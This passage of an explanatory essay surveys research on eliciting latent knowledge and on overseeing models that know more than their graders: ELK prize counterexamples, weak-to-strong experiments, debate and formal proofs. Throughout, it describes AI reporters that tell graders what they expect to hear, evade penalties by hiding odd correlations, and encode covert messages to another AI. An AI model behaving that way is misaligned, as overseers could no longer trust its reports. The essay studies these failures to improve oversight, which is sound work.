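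But a human simulator could copy an ideally thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would then match the operator's label whenever the predictor had detected the tampering, so the direct translator would lose its advantage. The two reporters would disagree only later, if the vault's AI exploited a fact about transistors that no human knew.

AI assistants could help people learn more about transistors, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a model to make predictions may take fewer resources than gaining an understanding that people can share. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If so, people with limited resources would always be somewhat behind the predictor.

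People might try to match the predictor's knowledge by adopting its model of the world. But that model might not include "diamond" as a concept, so they would have to find out which parts of it correspond to the diamond before they could label anything.

### Mismatched concepts and the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues call the search for this correspondence *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things and categories that someone uses to describe the world. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

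A correspondence can exist even when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose an AI attributes influenza to viruses, while the people around it blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests catch influenza at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should not blame miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that such cases have fuzzy boundaries and would judge a training method only by questions with a clear answer.

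In their most precise example, Christiano and colleagues imagine a world that consists entirely of cells in John Conway's Game of Life. The cells form a grid, and each is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

The predictor has learned these rules and assigns probabilities to possible histories of the whole grid. People in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 area. They explain changes in these totals by objects with characteristic sizes and movements. A type A object has size 4 and stays still, a type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and a type E has size 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid. People can predict that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34, although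 they don't know how its cells are arranged.

To find the probability that a certain place contains a D, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D. It adds the probabilities of all histories in which this pattern appears there at the right time. The human simulator converts each history into the totals that people would see, works out how likely they would think a D was from those totals, and averages the results, weighting each by its history's probability. If some other arrangement of cells changed the totals as a D does, the human simulator would report a D and the direct translator would not.

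For large enough objects, the direct translator can need a longer program than the human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain everything people believe about how objects behave. This is because the translator has to contain the pattern of every object, cell by cell. Suppose an E had 13 million cells instead of 13 in a larger version of this world. People's rule for an E would hardly change, because writing its size would take eight digits instead of two, but the translator's pattern would grow from 13 cells to 13 million.

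The direct translator can also need more computation, because it has to check every cell in the pattern. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations would become coarser as the objects grew, so simulating a person's reasoning would not get harder as quickly.

The result depends on the patterns having no short description. If a 13-million-cell object were one small part repeated many times, the translator could store the part and a rule for repeating it. The example therefore shows that translation can be more complex than simulating a person, but not how often it would be.

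### Does the predictor know about the theft?

The thought experiment assumes that the predictor knows the diamond is gone although its predicted video shows it still in place. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and leave the final decision to human judgment, but they do list signs of knowledge. One is that some feature of the predictor's calculations reliably varies with the fact in question, and this makes its predictions more accurate. Another is that the predictor understands how people use the relevant words, which rules out a simple misunderstanding of the question. By these standards, they argue, the existing training methods fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the predictor knew the truth.

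However, a correct prediction of the video is not always enough. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. Once the predictor has determined that the camera will show this picture, it can predict the video without working out whether the theft takes place, so it may detect the tampering but not the theft. In that case, people would do better to ask "Is the camera showing the real room?" than "Is the diamond still there?"

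A predictor that had learned only which pictures tend to follow which actions might not represent the theft at all. A reporter that failed to mention the theft would then not be concealing anything, but the diamond would be no safer. Even a perfectly honest reporter can warn people only about dangers that the predictor has detected.

### Is the Bayes net too simple?

A real neural network is unlikely to contain one tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, and expect a realistic predictor to combine rules of thumb, different models for different situations and methods that nobody has thought of. They defend the simplification on the grounds that they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons. They propose a method and then look for any possible case in which it would fail. A predictor that uses a Bayes net is possible, so a method that fails on it doesn't meet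 their standard.

They also think a realistic predictor would do something similar to inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time, and that it would be strange for a method to work on complicated predictors but fail on simple ones. But they accept that complexity could delay the problem. In what they call a caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for a realistic model with up to a trillion, because most of the model's parameters would serve other purposes.

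A single case in which both reporters fit the labels is enough to show that correct labels on easy questions don't guarantee honesty. But a simplified case can't show how often training would actually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were also unsure how much of the wider problem their example captured, because a predictor might itself train smaller models or search for plans while making a prediction, and those processes could have hidden knowledge of their own. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

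### A dictionary that makes every answer true

Another objection is that a reporter could translate from the predictor's calculations and still be useless. A translator is in effect a dictionary that links human words to parts of those calculations. The labels show which answers the teacher accepts, but not whether the reporter has linked "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds or to something else that gives the same answers.

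Accidental matches are common when there are few labels. Suppose the predictor contains a million yes-or-no quantities unrelated to the diamond, each behaving like an independent coin toss. With 10 labelled questions, about 980 of them would match every label by chance. With 40 questions, probably none would. But a reporter can also combine quantities, for example by checking whether an odd number of a chosen three are "yes". There are so many groups of three that about 150,000 of them would match all 40 labels.

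More labels would remove these coincidences too, but they would not remove a reporter that works backwards, which could predict what the teacher will say and then choose meanings for the words that make this answer true of the predictor's calculations. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any set of sentences in first-order logic (a standard formal language) that contains no contradiction is true under some interpretation. The teacher's answers can therefore be true under some choice of meanings even when the diamond is gone, as long as the predictor has enough parts for the words to refer to. Such a reporter has a dictionary, but it gives the same answers as the human simulator. It is still misreporting, because the person who asked about the diamond does not share its meaning of "diamond".

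Christiano and colleagues recognise the danger, though they don't discuss the objection in this form. They warn that when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's calculations, a reporter could invent the structure that people are looking for. The translator they want has to match the parts of the two nets that correspond to the same part of reality. That excludes a private meaning of "diamond", regardless of the labels. But they admit that they can't specify this match precisely, or explain why it should always exist.

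Christiano and colleagues were most excited about the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor's own calculations connect the two moments. A human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator looks for a story that a person would find consistent, as would a reporter that chose its dictionary to suit the teacher. If researchers could distinguish these reasons, they could reject the invented dictionary even when it matched every label. But Christiano and colleagues had no good account of what a "reason" is or how to use one in training.

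## Which policy does training find when both fit the data?

The simplest way to train an honest model is to use only questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that its honesty carries over to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues call this strategy naive, but they find it plausible that honesty would carry over. A model that predicts events already has to work out what is happening, so it may most naturally answer questions by putting its conclusions into words. On this view, training will find honesty because honesty is the simpler rule and training tends to find simple rules.

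There are two main reasons to doubt that training will find the honest policy. Errors in the labels can favour the human simulator, as the example with 10,000 questions showed. The model may also have learned to predict people for other purposes. It could then reuse that ability to answer questions, so honesty might not be the simpler rule.

### Is honesty the simpler rule?

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to a 2021 proposal by Christiano, compares an honest policy and a grader-predicting policy that draw the same conclusions about the world. The honest policy needs a complete set of rules for translating questions into the model's internal language and answers back into English. The grader-predicting policy can treat the question as a string of characters, find the model's conclusion about how a person who read that string would reply, and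 repeat the reply.

A model that can predict people must already contain a lot of information about how they use language, and the honest policy might reuse it. This is very plausible according to the post, which also describes two cases where it would not help. If the model represents people as networks of neurons, it may have no translation rules in a form that another part of the model could use. If it represents people's reasoning together with their mistakes, reusing the rules would copy the mistakes too.

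Christiano proposed offsetting the length of the translation rules by shortening the description of the rest of the model. Suppose the rules take 10,000 bits to describe (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), while predicting the grader's reply takes only 1,000. A training process that prefers short descriptions would choose the grader-predicting policy. Christiano suggested describing the model in two stages. The first stage contains both policies and everything in the model's picture of the world except the people. The second stage adds the people, but allows only versions of them for which the two policies agree on the training questions. If one in 2^10,000 possible versions qualifies, picking out the right one takes 10,000 fewer bits. Including both policies then adds 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits to the total description, the same as including the grader-predicting policy alone. At best this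 removes the honest policy's disadvantage, and developers would still need another way to favour honesty.

The follow-up describes many ways the proposal could fail. One revision required agreement only on questions that the modelled people should be able to understand, so people who understood nothing would pass automatically. If such people are simple to describe, the test no longer singles out people who use language properly, and the saving disappears. The post calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and describes it as close to fatal.

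### Penalties for the human simulator

Another approach is to keep the labels and add a penalty for some feature of how the human simulator works. If both reporters fit the labels equally well, training should settle on the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues examined several penalties and, for each, looked for a case where it would favour the wrong reporter.

They first considered complexity. Developers could train a separate reporter for a single question, so that the direct translator would need to define only a few human concepts, while the human simulator would still need the person's whole model of the world. But as the Game of Life example showed, the translator can be the longer program if the predictor's picture of the world is detailed enough. A definition of a person would be much longer in terms of atoms than in terms of solid objects.

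A penalty on computing time has a similar appeal and a similar weakness. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out, but in a very detailed model this can take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because developers could include training questions that require very difficult reasoning. The direct translator would have to answer these questions faster than the imitator, and it is not clear that enough such questions exist. For example, both reporters might fail to answer a question about an encrypted message.

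Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on what the camera shows, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears much later. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has predicted it, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted whether the camera will show the tear.

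Because this penalty rewards reporters for stopping early, a reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it established that either the diamond would stay or a person would believe that it had stayed. The robber described earlier, who first fixes the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out, would fool this reporter. It would establish that people were going to believe the diamond had stayed before the predictor had computed whether the theft would happen, and it would answer "yes" without waiting for that result.

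Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor and would produce nonsense with another, while a human simulator would work with any predictor that produced a video. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it was attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. If the predictor follows from a few simple laws, as a simulation of physics might, this check would add little to the simulator's length.

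### Odd correlations

A reporter's answers can each look reasonable but form an odd pattern together. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across the plans under consideration, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened.

Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera, and when X is present it assigns tampering a 49% probability. People can see X but don't know what it does, so they still estimate that probability at 1%. The table shows what this implies for 10,000 cases with X, assuming tampering and stopping the robber are independent.

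| | What a person expects | Direct translator's answers | Human simulator's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video shows the diamond in place | 199 | 4,951 | 4,951 |
| Tampering | 100 | 4,900 | 2,488 |
| Diamond safe | 100 | 100 | 2,488 |
| Tampering and diamond safe | 1 | 49 | 25 |
| The same, if the two were independent | 1 | 49 | 619 |

The diamond appears safe if the vault stops the robber, tampers with the camera or does both, so the predictor predicts that it will appear safe in 4,900 + 100 − 49 = 4,951 cases. The direct translator reports the predictor's conclusions, in which tampering and safety are independent.

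The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from each video. A person who sees the diamond in place thinks that tampering and a successful defence are each about 50% likely (100 in 199), and that there is only a 1 in 199 chance of both. Over 4,951 videos, this gives 2,488 cases of tampering and 2,488 safe diamonds, but only 25 cases of both. Independent events would coincide 619 times. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both where this calculation gives 0.25%, but the conclusion is the same.)

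The pattern arises because the diamond appears safe about 25 times as often as a person would expect. If it had appeared safe in only 199 cases, the human simulator's answers would have matched the person's expectations and shown no correlation. Penalising the negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator, and developers could apply this penalty without knowing how X works.

But a dishonest reporter could learn to hide the pattern. It would start from the human simulator's answers, find events whose correlation would look odd, and change some of the answers to remove that correlation. Choosing which answers to change would require information about where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor on many other plans would provide this, but perhaps with more computation than honest translation needs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice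 the size of the person's might detect the same mistakes. If the predictor were 10^12 times the size of the person's model, running this double-sized model many times would still take comparatively little computation. They call their argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation than faking it.

### The ELK prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited people to propose better methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*.

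Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This would seem to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If two cases have identical videos but the diamond is missing in only one, the simulator gives the same answer in both, while the translator gives different answers.

However, a reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. It predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, then picks one of the situations the person considers possible. If the person thinks a theft is 10% likely, the reporter says the diamond is gone in about one case in ten. It picks using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, the number from which a computer generates a random-looking sequence. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state, but its reports of theft are unrelated to whether a theft occurs.

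Other entrants wanted to reward only useful variation. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would get a higher reward if its answers helped. But the reporter could encode messages to the second AI in its choice of words. Restricting the wording would prevent this, but the reporter could still hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

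The researcher Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. Suppose a robber takes 1 second to put up a fake screen, then 0.5 seconds on the next attempt, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, although almost nothing has changed in the room. This method needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and differences in the predictor's internal state may be a poor one. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state very little but reverses the meaning.

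These counterexamples are all worst cases. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations may or may not come up in practice, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI researchers ran an early test of the optimists' hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a weak model as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. First they trained the weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a stronger model from the GPT-4 family on the weak model's labels, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. Their main measure was:

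performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student would have recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered anywhere from almost nothing to over 40%. They did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, usually recovering only about 10%. Reward models perform this same task, so it is the closest of the three to training on a grader's verdicts.

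The students did learn some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they share some of its mistakes. On the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse within their first pass through the training data. The researchers reduced the copying of errors on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

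Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that it may not hold for human supervisors. Training on human writing gives language models a great deal of practice at predicting what people will say but none at predicting a small model's mistakes, so they may copy human mistakes much more easily. The correct answers may also have been unusually easy to recover, because the models had probably read human discussions of similar questions.

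Later theory gives some support to this warning. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which a strong model outperforms its supervisor when it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the disagreement between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that depends on the setting. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Other explanations in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) include stopping training before the student has absorbed all the supervisor's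 errors.

A model trained on human writing can represent popular misconceptions, so it might also adopt them from its graders. These results don't show whether a student that copies an error also believes it, because the researchers measured only accuracy.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Models also encounter errors in the text they first learn from, before any grader judges their answers. To test which of these errors a model learns, Krestnikov (*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version the incorrect solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

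Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one incorrect solution. This can be misleading. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten incorrect ones, the correct solution is ten times as likely as each of them, although the model has only reproduced how often it saw right and wrong solutions. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible incorrect ones together, so that a score of 50% means no preference.

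A model with 86 million parameters preferred correct solutions to random errors 59.0% of the time. The usual comparison would have put that figure at 77.6%. The model preferred correct solutions to those following the consistent false rules only 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. In a similar experiment where consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

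Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on errors that followed a pattern the models could learn from one digit of the problem. Correct solutions received 43.1 to 44.7%, compared with 54.5 to 56.8% when the errors were random. The correct solution was still more probable than the false one that the pattern selected. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had shifted towards the false pattern or only become less confident in the correct answers.

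These results complicate the argument that models favor truth because it is simpler. Krestnikov had expected models to reject false rules more strongly when the rules took more information to store. An earlier version of the paper reported such an effect, but the improved measure did not support it. The correct solution received 55.6% when the false rule contained one constant and 51.3% when the rule contained 64. The models' slight preference for the truth over the one-constant rule is also an unexplained exception to the main finding. Whether a model could predict the error seemed to matter more, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with faulty checkers. However, Krestnikov's models were small and did not learn from graders, so the experiment tests which solutions they assigned higher probability and does not show that they knew one was false.

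### Probes trained on easy questions

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether models that give false answers still represent the true ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For example, in Bob's addition problems, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

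The researchers then trained probes on only the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that mentioned Alice. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter, in prompts that mentioned Bob. This resembles training on questions people can check and then relying on the result for questions they can't.

The best type of probe averaged 0.79 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It did worse on some subjects, recovering only 40% on a set of science questions.

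In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer that the model gives, so a probe could learn to detect either. Which one it learned depended partly on the layer, or stage of the model's processing, where the researchers placed it. Probes on the middle layers usually still detected the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, but those on later layers sometimes detected the model's false answer instead.

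Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that need few or no labels because they search for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. These methods rarely switched to Bob's answers, but they were less accurate. Adding the hard questions to the easy ones made them worse, and the share of the difference that one method recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

The test was easier than the SmartVault problem in at least one respect. Mallen and colleagues had trained the models to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have made the correct answers easier to find inside them. A model whose graders rewarded the same falsehoods in every context would not have been trained to give those correct answers. The probes did not change the models' answers, so anyone who asked a question in Bob's name would still have received the false answer.

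## What changes when the model knows more than its grader

Developers keep training more knowledgeable models, but the people who grade the answers may know no more than before. If so, a newer model will disagree with the graders' errors more often and may also predict them better. The model then loses more reward by answering honestly, so the incentive to misreport grows as models improve.

Suppose a grader is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and two models that answer honestly are both right on the other 900. The weaker model shares 80 of the grader's errors, so the grader accepts those 80 false answers and rejects its true answers to the other 20 questions, and the model earns 980 rewards. The stronger model shares only 5 of the errors, so the grader rejects its true answers to the other 95 questions, and it earns 905 rewards.

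| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's errors that the model shares | 80 | 5 |
| True answers if honest | 920 | 995 |
| Rewards if honest | 980 | 905 |
| Rewards for predicting every verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of honesty | 20 | 95 |
| True answers when predicting every verdict | 900 | 900 |

When both models answer honestly, the strong model gives 75 more true answers than the weak one, but its judged truthfulness is 90.5%, against 98% for the weak model. A developer who relied on the grader would conclude that the extra knowledge had made the model worse. If both models predicted every verdict of the grader, each would give 900 true answers, and the people asking would get no benefit from the strong model's extra knowledge.

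The strong model gains 95 rewards by predicting the grader only if it foresees all 95 of the grader's errors that it disagrees with. If it foresees 76 of them, and the weak model foresees 10 of its 20, the strong model gains 76 rewards and the weak model gains 10. The strong model would still gain more than the weak one if it foresaw only 11 errors. Training on more human writing probably improves both a model's knowledge of a subject and its ability to predict graders, but a model that learned physics from simulations might surpass its graders without getting better at predicting them.

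The argument applies once a model has caught up with its grader. If the weak model were also wrong on 200 of the 900 questions that the grader gets right, correcting those mistakes would earn it 200 more rewards for honest answers. As an honest model learns, its judged truthfulness can therefore rise for a long time before it starts to fall.

### How well graders keep up

Even experts find some AI-written answers hard to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems that require complete proofs. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the ten attempts were likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI had been confident about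 another attempt, but experts judged it incorrect. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports a concern that subtly wrong AI-written proofs could soon overwhelm reviewers.

People without expertise have more trouble. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. In one experiment, they could question an AI adviser that the researchers had told to argue for one of the statements, sometimes the false one. They chose correctly 51.25% of the time before the conversation and 48.75% afterwards, so the adviser's greater knowledge did not help them. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic,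 so these figures don't show how often people err in ordinary grading.

Developers can use AI graders instead, but these often make the same mistakes as the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because the judges tended to accept wrong answers that they would also have given. The weak model in the example benefits in the same way when the grader accepts its 80 honest mistakes.

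*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. This partly weakens the amplification argument, because if a strong model and a strong AI grader share the same misconceptions, the model loses little reward by stating them honestly. But training then leaves those misconceptions in place, and neither the model nor the grader can flag them.

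Panels of AI graders have the same weakness, as the earlier estimate for nine judges showed. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of any two of ten AI judges was 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that such a panel is worth gives:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 4.8 independent votes (1/0.21). Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two types tended to make the same errors.

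### Persuasion can add to the errors

In the thousand-question example, the grader's errors exist before the model answers. A persuasive model could also create new errors by making a false answer look well supported. In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published evidence that AI systems are better than skilled humans at changing people's minds. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

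In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

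Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information AI can produce. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0).

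These experiments measured changes in opinion, not mistakes about facts, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. They show that a model could influence its grader, but not that training on verdicts would teach it to do so. They also suggest that limiting how much a model can write in defence of its answer would be an easy precaution.

### Claims with and without a formal proof

Some mathematical claims can have a grader that persuasion doesn't affect. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a human reader.

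On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large number of new results from an internal model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. An earlier, much smaller release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean proof of every result.

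The October release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

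A Lean proof that followed the written argument would have failed at the wrong sign. Without a Lean proof, someone has to find such an error by reading, and few people are qualified to do this. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unformalised proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

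However, a Lean proof certifies only the statement written in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. This showed that the theorem was true and the formal proof valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

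Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the closest Lean result is weaker than the written one because it needs information about five extra derivatives of a function instead of four. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

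A formal result can also differ from its public description. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object, and presented this as part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. Physicists who assessed the work mainly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims, as Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, and that check would not settle his objection.

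If a model earns its reward only when the proof checker Lean accepts its proof, it gains nothing from a plausible but false step. But if the model also writes the formal statement, it could earn the reward by proving something easier than people asked for. Formal proof removes predictable errors in judging whether the steps are valid, but unless someone independently checks the statement, there can still be predictable errors in judging what the model has proved. Most questions outside mathematics and software have no precise formal version, so a developer can't use this kind of grader for them.

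### Debate between models

The main reply to the amplification argument is that developers can strengthen the grader as the model improves. To bring the strong model's penalty for honesty back down to 20, they would need a grader who made only about 21 errors instead of 100, assuming the model still disagreed with 95% of them. But correcting 60 errors would not help if the new grading method introduced 60 others that the model could foresee just as easily. Several proposals use AI systems to help the grader, in the hope that this help will improve as the models do.

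In *debate*, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. A false answer should be harder to defend against an opponent who knows as much as the speaker. For example, a grader who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon might change their mind when a debater points out that the wall is only a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 km away.

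Debate works when the grader lacks a piece of information and can recognise its importance. It doesn't help if the grader always prefers the more confident speaker, because the model defending the false answer can learn to sound confident. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a grader's systematic errors could allow a dishonest debater to win. The grader would then make its predictable error when choosing between debaters instead of when judging the original question.

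In their own experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, whereas questioning a single adviser had not improved it. In another experiment, the accuracy of groups of judges using weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after this improvement, the groups chose the wrong one of two statements more than a third of the time.

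Debate had mixed results for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. More diverse panels reversed this pattern.

These debaters had not trained against their judges, so they had no chance to learn the judges' weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe other studies in which debaters did train this way. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training with an AI grader.

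### AI-written critiques

A simpler method is to have a second model review an answer before the grader decides. This critic doesn't have to oppose the answer, which avoids forcing a model to defend a claim it believes is false.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with automatically checkable answers. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, another copy of the model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They compared the verdicts with those of a judge that heard only the proposer.

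The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the more important error to reduce because it rewards falsehoods. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

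Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of simply reporting them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where the judge checked much less on its own once a critic was involved. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they don't know whether the pattern holds where answers are harder to verify.

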